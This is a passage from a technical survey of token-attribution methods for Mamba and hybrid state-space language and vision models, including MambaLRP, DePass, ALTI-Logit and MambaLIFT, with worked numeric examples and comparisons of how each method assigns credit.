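$$A^{(l)} = I + \left( \overline{\nabla \hat{y}^{(l)}} \odot \overline{\alpha^{(l)}} \right)^{+}$$

The bars denote averages over channels, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. $\nabla \hat{y}^{(l)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output, so the gate influences the result. The method then multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does.

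Mamba-Attribution adapts a transformer method that multiplies the gradient of each head's attention by a relevance score for that head, then averages the products. Mamba-Attribution instead averages the gradients and the weights separately before multiplying them, which can erase a consistent effect. If one channel has a gradient and a weight of +1 and another has a gradient and a weight of −1, the product is +1 in both channels, but both averages are zero.

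Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class. A patch of water that lowers the score for "car" then looks the same as a patch that has no effect.

### ALTI-Logit

ALTI's shares are better suited to multiplication across layers than Mamba's raw weights, because they are never negative and add up to one. They also reflect how much the residual path actually contributes, instead of fixing its share at one half. The difference can be large, since most of a token's new vector in BERT-base comes from the token itself. For Mamba, LATIM's vectors describe only what the block adds to the residual stream, so we have to add each token's old vector to its own contribution before computing the shares.

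ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these shares with logit contributions. If $C^{(l)}$ is the matrix of ALTI shares in layer $l$, then $M^{(l-1)} = C^{(l-1)} \cdots C^{(1)}$ estimates how much of each vector entering layer $l$ came from each input token. The score of token $s$ for word $w$ at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{l} \sum_{j \le i} \left( T_i^{(l)}(x_j) \cdot U_w \right) M_{js}^{(l-1)}$$

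For example, suppose two positions in a layer contribute 10 and 4 to a logit. If an earlier word makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, it receives a score of $5 + 1 = 6$.

ALTI-Logit keeps the sign of each layer's direct contribution to the logit, but the shares it uses to trace that contribution back to the input tokens are unsigned. The shares also ignore which part of a vector the later layer used. Suppose token $a$ contributes $(4, 0)$ to a vector and token $b$ contributes $(0, 1)$, so ALTI gives them shares of 80% and 20%. If the next layer uses only the second coordinate and adds 10 to the logit, all 10 depend on token $b$, but ALTI-Logit assigns 8 to $a$ and 2 to $b$.

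ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the output of feed-forward layers back to tokens either. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the token scores therefore add up to the logit only if you include a separate term for each feed-forward layer and any biases. A model made only of Mamba blocks has no feed-forward layers, but most hybrids do.

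Arras and colleagues compared attribution methods on a task in which the correct answer is the subject of a given verb. They scored each method by averaging one divided by the rank of the first correct token, so a perfect score is 1. AttnLRP passes relevance backward and, unlike ALTI-Logit, assigns some of it to the queries and keys that determine the attention weights.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | AttnLRP | Random scores |
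|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. In their Llama examples, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the start-of-text marker, which would fit the bias towards the first token. Since the ranking of methods changes between two transformers, results on transformers are weak evidence about which method will work best on Mamba.

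### Carrying each token's part through the network

We can avoid converting vectors to numbers at every layer by carrying the vectors themselves to the end. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, do this for transformers. DePass splits the vector at each position into one component per input token. At the start, each position has a single nonzero component, its own embedding. The components then pass through the model as follows:

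1. **Normalization** divides every component by the divisor from the original run.
2. **Attention** mixes the components of different positions using the original attention weights.
3. **Feed-forward layers** divide each neuron's output among the components.
4. **The final matrix** turns each component into a contribution to the logit.

The components always add up to the model's actual vector. In the example with tokens $a$ and $b$, this method would correctly give all 10 logits to $b$.

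The feed-forward step is less convincing. DePass computes how strongly each component drives a neuron and turns these values into shares with a softmax. Values of 2, 0 and −1 become 84%, 11% and 4%, so a token that has no effect on the neuron's input gets 11% of the neuron's output. If the text had 1,000 such tokens, the token with a value of 2 would get less than 1%, even though the contributions would still add up exactly to the output.

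Hong and colleagues also tested DePass by putting a false statement in a prompt and masking the tokens that, according to DePass, contributed most to a direction associated with untruthfulness. The false statement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 61% to 3%. Masking with DePass raised it to 59%, compared with 16% for an earlier masking method. The earlier method did better in some other cases, such as a multiple-choice test with Qwen2-7B, where it scored 68% and DePass scored 65%.

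A Mamba version could use the rules from the exact frozen decomposition for the rest of the block and keep biases as an extra component. Freezing $\sigma(\psi)$ in SiLU would also avoid the softmax problem. The recurrence would run once per component with the original coefficients, giving each token its own state, and these states would add up to the real one at every position.

The main difficulty is memory. The state of a layer in Nemotron 3 Ultra contains about 2.1 million numbers, so storing a separate state for each of 1,000 tokens would take about 2.1 billion. Processing one component at a time would use less memory but require 1,000 runs. But because every step is linear under these rules, a single backward pass can compute all the tokens' contributions to one logit without storing their components.

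The methods lose different information on the way to a final score:

| Method | What it combines across layers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout for Mamba | Averaged weights | Input sizes, channel detail, the rest of the block |
| Mamba-Attribution | Averaged weights times averaged gradients | The same channel detail, and negative evidence |
| ALTI-Logit | Signed logit contributions, traced back with unsigned shares | Signs and directions in earlier layers, feed-forward sources |
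| DePass | Whole vectors | Credit for setting the frozen factors |

The other methods don't fully credit tokens for setting these factors either, although the gradients in Mamba-Attribution reflect some of those effects.

### Hybrid models

*Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) writes each attention or Mamba layer as a matrix applied to the input sequence. This makes it easy to multiply the matrices of a hybrid's layers, but the product is hard to interpret. Mamba's weights, unlike attention's, can be negative and have no fixed scale, so the Mamba layers could dominate the product or barely affect it for reasons unrelated to their importance.

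Contribution vectors avoid the mismatch in scale because both kinds of layer add to the same residual stream. Norms, ALTI shares and logit projections are therefore in the same units for both. A DePass-style calculation could also pass components through both kinds of layer if it had a rule for the feed-forward or mixture-of-experts layers in between.

The effects that frozen coefficients leave out may matter more in hybrids. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that require two lookups. If a text contains "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", the model must first find "Alice" to locate the ball. They copied the hidden state at the last token from one story into another, where "Alice" led to a different place, and checked which place the model then favoured.

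In the hybrids Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the state was most useful for looking up Alice's location just before the last attention layer. After that layer, it mainly favoured the answer from the original story. Attention accounted for 95% of this change in Nemotron-H, although only four of its 28 token-mixing layers use attention. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a story about Bob, part of the lookup moved to Bob's location. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) similarly concludes that linear-attention layers help build the query and softmax attention performs the lookup.

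Any attribution that freezes attention weights has this problem. The word "garden" gets credit because it supplies the content that attention retrieves. The sentence about the ball helped determine the attention weights, but that influence passes through the query, which the attribution treats as fixed. The Mamba layers could therefore be essential to the answer and still receive little credit. AttnLRP would recover some of this influence in the attention layers because it assigns relevance to queries and keys.

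Researchers disagree about whether retrieval in hybrid models depends only on attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found that removing attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced retrieval accuracy to 0%, and concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. But Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers after the last attention layer, and in some hybrids this multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Removing attention also removes whatever the later recurrent layers need from it, so a score of 0% doesn't show that those layers retrieve nothing.

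These experiments intervene on layers and hidden states and don't score each input token, but they could help check a token attribution for a hybrid, for example by testing whether the model needs the layers with large contributions. Such a check requires care, because a layer with a large contribution could look unimportant when removed alone if other layers of the same type make up for it. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced a single block's output with its average in a hybrid image model, which lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on model size. Adding a perturbation of the same size with its channels shuffled did almost the same damage, so most of the drop came from where the change occurred and not from what the block had computed. Replacing all the Mamba blocks or all the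 attention blocks together did 3.7 to 8.4 times the summed damage of the single replacements, far more than shuffled perturbations did.

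## Passing relevance backward from the output: MambaLRP

DePass follows each token's contribution forward through the network to the logit. We can also work backward, dividing the logit for "Paris" among the numbers in the last layer, then dividing each of those shares among the numbers in the layer before, until we reach the input tokens. Researchers call these shares relevance. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to Mamba and gives every token one signed score for a chosen logit. It never reduces a vector to a single number between layers, so it keeps the signs and directions that rollout loses.

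### Gradient times input

The simplest backward method multiplies each input number by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that number changes. For a token with several coordinates, we add up the products:

$$R(x_j) = \sum_d x_{j,d}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{j,d}}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for $3a + 2b$, and the scores $3a$ and $2b$ add up to the output. For the earlier product $ab$, the scores add up to twice the output.

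By Euler's theorem, if multiplying all the inputs by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, the gradient-times-input scores add up to $k$ times the output. A linear layer has $k = 1$ and a product of two inputs has $k = 2$. Normalization has $k = 0$, because doubling every input leaves the result unchanged (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero), so its inputs' scores add up to zero. Gradient times input can therefore count part of a network twice and another part not at all.

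### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a way to rule this out. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets the relevance of the output equal to $f(x)$ and requires every layer to have the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{k \in \text{layer } l+1} R_k = \sum_{i \in \text{layer } l} R_i = \dots = \sum_{i \in \text{input}} R_i$$

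This is the conservation axiom: the relevance entering a layer equals the relevance leaving it. Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints and not by a single algorithm, so many different rules qualify. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input supplied:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the value of input $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $k$. If two inputs supply 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 10, they receive 15 and −5.

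Shrikumar and colleagues showed that this rule is gradient times input in disguise, at least for networks whose activation functions are piecewise linear. In a linear layer without biases, the denominator is the neuron's own value $a_k$. Writing $c_k = R_k / a_k$ turns the rule into

$$c_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\, c_k$$

which is how a gradient passes backward through a linear layer. The relevance $a_i c_i$ is then the input times its gradient. Computing it this way also avoids dividing by a total near zero. When contributions of +1, +1 and −2 cancel, the proportional rule has a zero in the denominator, but the gradient version still gives each token its contribution times the gradient from above.

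Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore started with gradient times input, looked for the operations in Mamba that change the total, and modified those.

### Where conservation breaks in Mamba

**SiLU.** For $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, the relevance of the input is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2$$

The first term on the right is the relevance of the output, and the second is an error. With $x = 2$ and a gradient of 1 from above, the output is 1.76 but the input's relevance is 2.18. SiLU reaches its minimum near $x = -1.28$, so its slope there is zero and the input's relevance is 0, although the output is −0.28.

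The fix is to compute $\sigma(x)$ and then treat it as a constant:

$$y = x\,[\sigma(x)]_{\text{cst}}$$

In code, this takes one "detach" command, which stops gradients from passing through a number. The result is the same frozen $\sigma$ that Wolf and colleagues use.

**The coefficients of the recurrence.** Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare the relevance of the input $x_t$ and the old state $h_{t-1}$ with that of the quantities they feed, the new state $h_t$ and the previous output $y_{t-1}$:

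$$R(x_t) + R(h_{t-1}) = R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}) + E_t, \qquad E_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t}\left(\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial x_t}\,x_t + \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,h_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_{t-1}$. For the derivation, MambaLRP includes each input in the state, so that $C$ depends on the state. This doesn't change what the layer computes. The error $E_t$ exists only because the coefficients depend on the input.

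Suppose that the old state is 4, the current token's value is $x = 1$, $A = -1$, $B = 1$, and the step size equals $x$. The new state is $4e^{-x} + x^2 = 1.47 + 1 = 2.47$. Gradient times input assigns 1.47 to the old state and 0.53 to the current token. The 0.53 combines 2 from the $x^2$ term, which is twice the correct amount, with −1.47 from the token's effect on the decay. The total is therefore 2.00 instead of 2.47. Holding $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ constant gives 1.47 to the old state and 1 to the token, which add up to 2.47.

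**The gate.** The block multiplies the recurrence's output $z_A$ by the gate $z_B$. With the first two fixes in place, and leaving biases aside, both are linear functions of the block's input, so their product is quadratic and gradient times input doubles the relevance. If $z_A = 2x$, $z_B = x$ and $x = 3$, the output is $2x^2 = 18$. The slope is $4x = 12$, and multiplying it by 3 gives 36. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold half of the product constant:

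$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{cst}}$$

The output is still 18, but the slope falls to 6 and the relevance to 18, with each factor receiving 9.

The doubling can change the ranking of tokens because it doesn't affect all relevance equally. The residual stream carries some relevance around each block, and that part doesn't double. A path through $k$ blocks is therefore overweighted by a factor of $2^k$ relative to a path that bypasses them. For ten blocks, the factor is 1,024.

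Normalization also needs a fix, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take from *XAI for Transformers* (2022). That paper found similar failures of conservation in transformers and repaired them by detaching parts of the forward computation. For normalization, this means holding the divisor constant.

With these changes, MambaLRP is ordinary gradient times input on the modified model. It requires one forward and one backward pass, without building the tables of weights. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba with optimized GPU code, an explanation took 0.03 seconds, about the same as plain gradient times input. Integrated gradients took 0.97 seconds because it repeats the calculation at 30 points. MambaLRP must store the model's activations for the backward pass, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

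### The same weights, read in the other direction

Once the coefficients are constants, the gradient of $y_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ from unrolling the recurrence. The relevance that reaches $x_j$ is therefore

$$R(x_j) = \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}\, \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Each output position divides its relevance in proportion to the contributions $\alpha_{ij} x_j$, as in the forward decomposition. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* likewise states that relevance propagates through the recurrence without problems once its coefficients are fixed.

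The two directions give different results at the gate. Wolf and colleagues hold the gate constant, so all the credit passes to the recurrence's output and from there to the stored tokens. MambaLRP assigns half the credit to the gate, which the block computes from the current position alone. In the earlier two-token block with an output of 4.25, the frozen gate gave token 1 a contribution of 2.49, or 59%. Under the half rule, token 1 gets 1.25, or 29%, which is the average of the 59% from freezing the gate and the 0% from freezing the recurrence's output.

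A language model makes its prediction from the last position, and half of the relevance that enters each block at that position stays there. In a passkey test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the token just before the generated one usually had the highest score, with the passkey second. The half rule may be part of the reason, although the last token also has a direct path to the logit through the residual stream. In deeper layers, relevance that stays at the last position doesn't necessarily belong to the last token, because the vector there already contains information from earlier tokens. The backward pass through the earlier layers can still return some of that relevance to those tokens.

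The methods can also differ at the convolution. For language models, MambaLRP divides relevance in proportion to the pieces each token supplies, which matches the forward decomposition. For image models, it uses a variant, the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to pieces with the same sign as their total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues set γ to 0.25, so if the pieces are 3 and −1, the 3 counts as 3.75. An output relevance of 2 then splits into 2.73 and −0.73 instead of 3 and −1. The total stays the same, but opposing pieces become smaller, which is meant to reduce the noise in gradients of deep networks.

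The γ-rule helps little here. Using it only in the convolutions raised a small Vision Mamba's score on a faithfulness test from 4.684 to 4.715, but using it in the block's input and output projections as well lowered the score to 4.196. The rule brought no visible benefit in language models.

### Which rules matter

To test the three Mamba-specific rules, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues switched them off one at a time. They masked words or pixels in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and tracked the logit of the predicted class. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, where higher is better and random rankings score about zero. The next table also includes a separate test where they held the gate constant instead of using the half rule.

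| Version | Conserves relevance, apart from biases? | Film reviews, Mamba-130M | ImageNet, Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | Yes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No SiLU rule | No | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No gate rule | No | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant | Yes | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No rule for the recurrence | No | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The rule for the recurrence matters by far the most. Without it, the score falls by 71% on film reviews and 97% on images. The SiLU rule hardly matters, and Wolf and colleagues likewise found that leaving the activation out of their table made little difference.

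Ignoring a token's effect on the coefficients greatly improves the explanation in the last row. This shows that the gradient is a poor way to measure the effect, but not that the effect is unimportant. In the example with an old state of 4, a token with a value of 1 erases 2.53 of it, and gradient times input gives the token −1.47. A token with a value of 5 erases 3.97, nearly all of the old state, but gets only −0.13 because the decay curve is almost flat there. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls this the saturation problem and notes that multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't solve it. A method that measured the whole change instead of the slope might give useful credit for erasing.

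The gate result is harder to explain. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes several ways to divide relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. For the example with a signal of 6 and a gate of 3, they give:

| Rule | Signal | Gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| In proportion to the values | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Half each | 9 | 9 | 18 |

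*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compared such rules on LSTMs, an older type of gated recurrent network, and found that giving all the relevance to the signal worked best on standard models. On an LSTM redesigned for relevance propagation, giving the gates a share helped to detect relevant events earlier. In Mamba, splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal worked better than giving it all to the signal on both datasets, possibly because Mamba's gate has no upper limit and can carry more of the content itself, while an LSTM's gates usually lie between 0 and 1 and mostly control how much passes through.

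The half rule also has a precedent in the work of Shrikumar and colleagues, who divided the joint effect of two factors equally. If both factors have a baseline of zero, their formula gives half of the product to each. MambaLRP applies the half rule only to the gate. For products in the recurrence, such as $\bar{B}_t x_t$ and $C_t h_t$, it assigns all the relevance to the signal ($x_t$ or $h_t$) and none to the coefficient ($\bar{B}_t$ or $C_t$).

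The comparison also matters for forward decompositions because, in a language model, MambaLRP with a constant gate gives the same scores as carrying the exact frozen decomposition through every layer. The half rule therefore outperformed the natural Mamba version of DePass on film reviews. Two datasets are too few to establish that it would do so in general, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the proportional rule.

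### What biases leave over

MambaLRP's rules don't conserve relevance perfectly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the sum of the relevance scores against the logit for film reviews and photographs. Plain gradient times input gave sums far from the logit. MambaLRP's sums were much closer, but a gap remained, which the researchers attribute to biases in the linear and convolution layers.

If a layer computes $3x + 2$ and $x = 1$, the output is 5. The input receives 3 of this, and the 2 from the bias is left unassigned, like the convolution's bias in the forward decomposition. The bias in the step-size formula leaves nothing unassigned, because the step size is part of the frozen coefficients and receives no relevance.

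We could remove the gap by dividing each bias equally among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in one of their examples. The scores would then add up to the logit, but the added amounts would not show which token mattered. Keeping the biases as a separate term is more informative. This term can be large. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) measured median gaps of 19% and 31% of the logit for MambaLRP on two sizes of VMamba, an image model with more additive constants than the one Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used.

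### Is conservation a reason to believe an explanation?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues argue that conservation keeps a method from artificially amplifying or suppressing relevance as it passes backward. The $2^k$ error at the gates shows that such distortion can happen. But conservation constrains only the total relevance, so a method can satisfy it and still divide the relevance badly among the tokens.

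Bach and colleagues made this point when they introduced the axiom. For a linear classifier, they describe a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. With contributions of 3 and −1, the output is 2, and the rule assigns 1.5 and 0.5. The scores add up to 2, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Giving every token an equal share of the logit would also satisfy the axiom.

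You can make any method conserve the overall total by multiplying all its scores by the same number. Halving the 36 in the gate example gives 18 without any new rule. If the multiplier is positive, the ranking of the tokens and the result of a masking test like the one above don't change. So any benefit must come from conserving relevance at each operation inside the network, which changes how much relevance reaches each token.

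The ablation provides some evidence for this, since every rule that restored conservation also raised the score. But each rule changed how relevance was divided as well as its total. Comparing two treatments of the gate separates these effects. Holding the gate constant conserves relevance, while using no gate rule doubles it in every block, yet using no rule scored higher on both datasets (1.721 against 1.577 and 4.022 against 3.592). In this case, giving the gate some relevance helped more than conserving the total.

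Conservation is more useful for checking the code. As with a forward sum, a mismatch reveals a path that the code omits or counts twice. Kakati and Puhan call conservation an accounting property, and they audited their own method at 138 points inside the smaller VMamba. They also planted four errors in the code to see whether their tests would catch them. One was a wrong derivative for SiLU that applied only where an activation was the same for the image and the reference input. Their method multiplies each derivative-like factor by the difference between the two activations, so the wrong factor was multiplied by zero and the totals still matched. They caught the error only by checking that the factors approached the true gradient as the difference between the two inputs shrank.

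## Crediting a token for changing how other tokens are stored

Wolf et al., Pitorro and Treviso, and Rezaei Jafari et al. treat the recurrence's coefficients as constants. A token therefore gets no credit for setting the step size that erases earlier tokens or the read factor that determines which parts of the state reach the output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues observe that a layer with frozen coefficients amounts to a standard, non-selective SSM for that one input. Selection is what Mamba adds to S4, so an attribution with frozen coefficients leaves out the layer's most distinctive behaviour. Suppose a text contains two unrelated documents, and the layer responds to the marker between them with a large step size that clears the state. Every later prediction depends on that erasure, but the marker gets credit only for the content it added to the state.

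### Splitting one state in several ways

In the three-token example with inputs 4, 1 and −1, the state is 4 after the first token. The second token halves this and adds 2, so the state is 4 again. With frozen coefficients, the first two tokens each contribute 2 to this state.

Setting the second token's step size to zero removes it completely. This makes $\bar{A}_2 = 1$ and $\bar{B}_2 = 0$, so the state stays at 4, and the effect of removing the second token is 0. Removing the first token instead leaves a state of 2, so its removal effect is 2. The two effects add up to 2, so they don't divide the state of 4 between the tokens.

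The frozen contribution measures the effect of removing only a token's content and keeping its decay factor. If we set the second token's value to zero but leave its decay factor at 0.5, the state falls from 4 to 2, and this drop of 2 equals the token's frozen contribution.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a compromise between these measurements. It averages the effect of adding a token over every order in which the tokens could be added:

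$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, and $v(S)$ is the state when only the tokens in $S$ are present. In the example, the first token alone gives a state of 4, the second alone gives 2, and both together give 4. There are only two orders to average:

| Order in which we add the tokens | Token 1 adds | Token 2 adds |
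|---|---|---|
| Token 1, then token 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Token 2, then token 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 1 |

All three rows add up to 4. They differ only in how they assign the 2 that the second token erased. The first row subtracts it from the second token's contribution, the second row subtracts it from the first token's, and the Shapley value subtracts 1 from each.

The second row is also the frozen split. Adding tokens from last to first gives the frozen split for longer sequences too, as long as each position's coefficients depend only on the token at that position. Each new token comes before all those already present, so it can't erase any of them, and they shrink its contribution exactly as they do in the full sequence. The frozen split is therefore the result of one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over.

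Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for most texts because $n$ tokens have $2^n$ subsets, which is about a million for only 20 tokens. Deletion also can't measure a token's credit for reading the state, since deleting the token at position $i$ removes the output at that position. Practical methods need to replace the token with something instead.

### When a token acts only through a gate

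Whether a token deserves credit for controlling other tokens was already a question for LSTMs. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports evidence on both sides.

In one experiment, the researchers removed up to five words from film reviews, in order of relevance. Passing all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate was among the best methods, while the rules that gave the gate a share did barely better than removing words at random. In another, they trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add two numbers from a longer sequence, then measured the correlation between each number's relevance and its value. It was above 0.999 for both numbers when the signal received all the relevance, but only 0.29 for the first and 0.51 for the second when the signal and gate shared it equally.

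These results seem to favour giving gates no credit, but they don't cover the kind of input that the dispute is about, one that serves only to mark which numbers to add. The researchers designed the addition task without such markers because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should receive.

In their third experiment, an agent moves along a line and can pick up a moneybag and some coins, but only coins collected after the moneybag count towards its reward. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the reward from the agent's moves. The network learned to store the fact that the agent had the moneybag, which opened an input gate that let it count coins. When the gates received no relevance, the coins got credit but the moneybag got none, although the coins would have earned no reward without it. The equal split and the proportional split both gave the moneybag credit. *RUDDER* (2018),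 which also analyses LSTMs with relevance propagation, notes that a network may use gates that receive no relevance, which may lead to inconsistencies.

Yarden and colleagues' phone-book experiment with Mamba-2 has a similar structure, with the word "target" as the moneybag and the phone number after it as the coins. "Target" helped the model mainly by changing the number's step sizes. An attribution that freezes those step sizes credits the stored digits but gives "target" no credit for causing the model to store them more strongly.

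### Explaining a change from a reference

The natural way to credit a coefficient is to measure how much it changed. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* introduced DeepLIFT, which runs the network on the actual input and on a neutral or default reference input, then explains the difference between the two outputs. For handwritten digits, the reference was an all-black image, which matches the background. For DNA, it was either the average frequency of each letter or a set of shuffled sequences.

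DeepLIFT passes a multiplier backward through the network. For a function with a single input, $y = g(x)$, the multiplier is

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{g(x) - g(x^0)}{x - x^0}$$

where $x^0$ is the value in the reference run. It plays the part of a slope, but measures the whole change instead of the rate of change at one point. Multiplying it by $\Delta x$ gives the contribution.

This solves the saturation problem, in which a token with a step size of 5 earlier received an attribution of only −0.13 for erasing 3.97 of an old state of 4. As the step size rises from a baseline of zero to 5, the decay factor falls from 1 to 0.007. If the old state is 4 in both runs, the token receives the full −3.97.

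Kakati and Puhan built MambaLIFT on this principle. They developed it for VMamba, an image model that reads the patches of an image in four different orders and merges the results. MambaLIFT explains

$$\Delta f_c = f_c(x) - f_c(x^0)$$

which is the difference between the logit of class $c$ for the actual image and its logit for the reference. For their main experiments, they used four images of random noise as references and averaged the four explanations.

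### How MambaLIFT divides a product

For a product $y = ab$, both factors can differ from their reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$. The total change is

$$\Delta y = b^0 \Delta a + a^0 \Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

The first two terms each belong to one factor. The last exists only because both factors changed, and Kakati and Puhan divide it equally:

$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

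Each factor's credit is its change from its reference value, multiplied by the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. For a single product, this credit is the Shapley value.

In the two-token example, let the reference be a run with both tokens absent, so the state is 0 and the decay factor is 1. At the second position, the old state has changed from 0 to 4 and the decay factor from 1 to 0.5. The change in the old state, multiplied by the average decay factor, contributes $4 \times 0.75 = 3$, which is credited to the first token. The change in the decay factor, multiplied by the average old state, contributes $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$. The second token set the decay factor and also wrote 2, so its total is $-1 + 2 = 1$. These totals match the Shapley split.

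The amount that the layer writes into the state is a product of three factors: the step size, the write factor $B$ and the input. For $y = abc$, the rule is

$$R_a = b^0c^0\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}c^0\Delta a\,\Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}b^0\Delta a\,\Delta c + \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta a\,\Delta b\,\Delta c$$

and the same pattern applies to $b$ and $c$. Suppose that $B$ is 1 in both runs, the step size rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the input rises from 2 to 3. The amount written rises from 0.2 to 1.5. The step size gets 1.0 of this change and the input gets 0.3, so the layer's decision to write more strongly mattered more than the new content.

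The three factors all come from the same position, so this rule doesn't move credit between positions within the layer, but the rules for decay and reading do. When the layer reads the state, MambaLIFT divides credit for the product $C_t h_t$ between the tokens that filled the state and the token that set $C_t$. If $h_t$ changes from 0 to 4 and $C_t$ from 1 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 8. MambaLIFT assigns 6 to the tokens that filled the state and 2 to the token that set $C_t$. With frozen coefficients, all 8 would go to the tokens that filled the state.

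To follow content over many positions, MambaLIFT replaces the survival factor with a product of averages:

$$\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \left( \bar{A}_k^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta \bar{A}_k \right)$$

Each term lies halfway between the reference decay and the actual decay, so we can call this the midpoint rule. Over more than one step, it no longer matches the Shapley value. The third token in the example has a decay factor of 0.25 and writes −1, which brings the state to 0. The possible splits of that final state are:

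| Split | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen coefficients | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Midpoint rule | 1.875 | 0.625 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 0.75 | −2.75 | 0 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.5 | 0 | −4 | −3.5 |

The third token changed the state from 4 to 0, but the frozen split gives it only −1. The midpoint rule comes much closer to the Shapley value without testing every subset. Kakati and Puhan state that MambaLIFT's complete explanation is not a Shapley attribution of the network, even though its rules for individual products are Shapley attributions of those products.

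Rules that conserve the total at every operation can also give no credit to an input that affects the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes a small network that outputs the smaller of two numbers. If the inputs are 5 and 3 and the reference is zero for both, the ratio rule above gives all the credit to the 3 and none to the 5. Setting either input to zero would make the output zero, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. MambaLIFT uses the same ratio rule for its activation functions.

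MambaLIFT also credits inputs for changing the normalization, which the frozen decomposition doesn't do. Kakati and Puhan treat normalization as another product, the centred input times the inverse of the divisor, and divide the joint change equally between the two factors. They then pass the divisor's share back to the inputs that determined the divisor.

### Content, selection, skip and memory

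Because MambaLIFT gives the coefficients their own credit, it can report how much relevance passes through each part of the layer:

| Share | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Content | The input that the layer writes into the state |
| Selection | The step size, the write factor $B$ and the read factor $C$ |
| Skip | The direct path $D$, which bypasses the state |

Content, selection and skip add up to the relevance of the whole scan. Kakati and Puhan also report a memory share, the part that the layer reads out at least one step after it enters the state. This share overlaps with content and selection, so adding it to them would count some relevance twice.

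In VMamba-T, the smaller of the two models studied, content had positive relevance in all 14 blocks, while selection had negative relevance in nine. Negative relevance for selection means that the actual step sizes and read and write factors lowered the class logit compared with those from the noise images. Memory's share of the scan's relevance was 21% in the first block and between 59% and 76% in the third of the model's four stages. In several blocks, relevance travelled an average of 24 to 41 steps. The residual path, which bypasses each block's computation, had the largest share of relevance in every block, between 38% and 84%.

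### Conservation to seven digits

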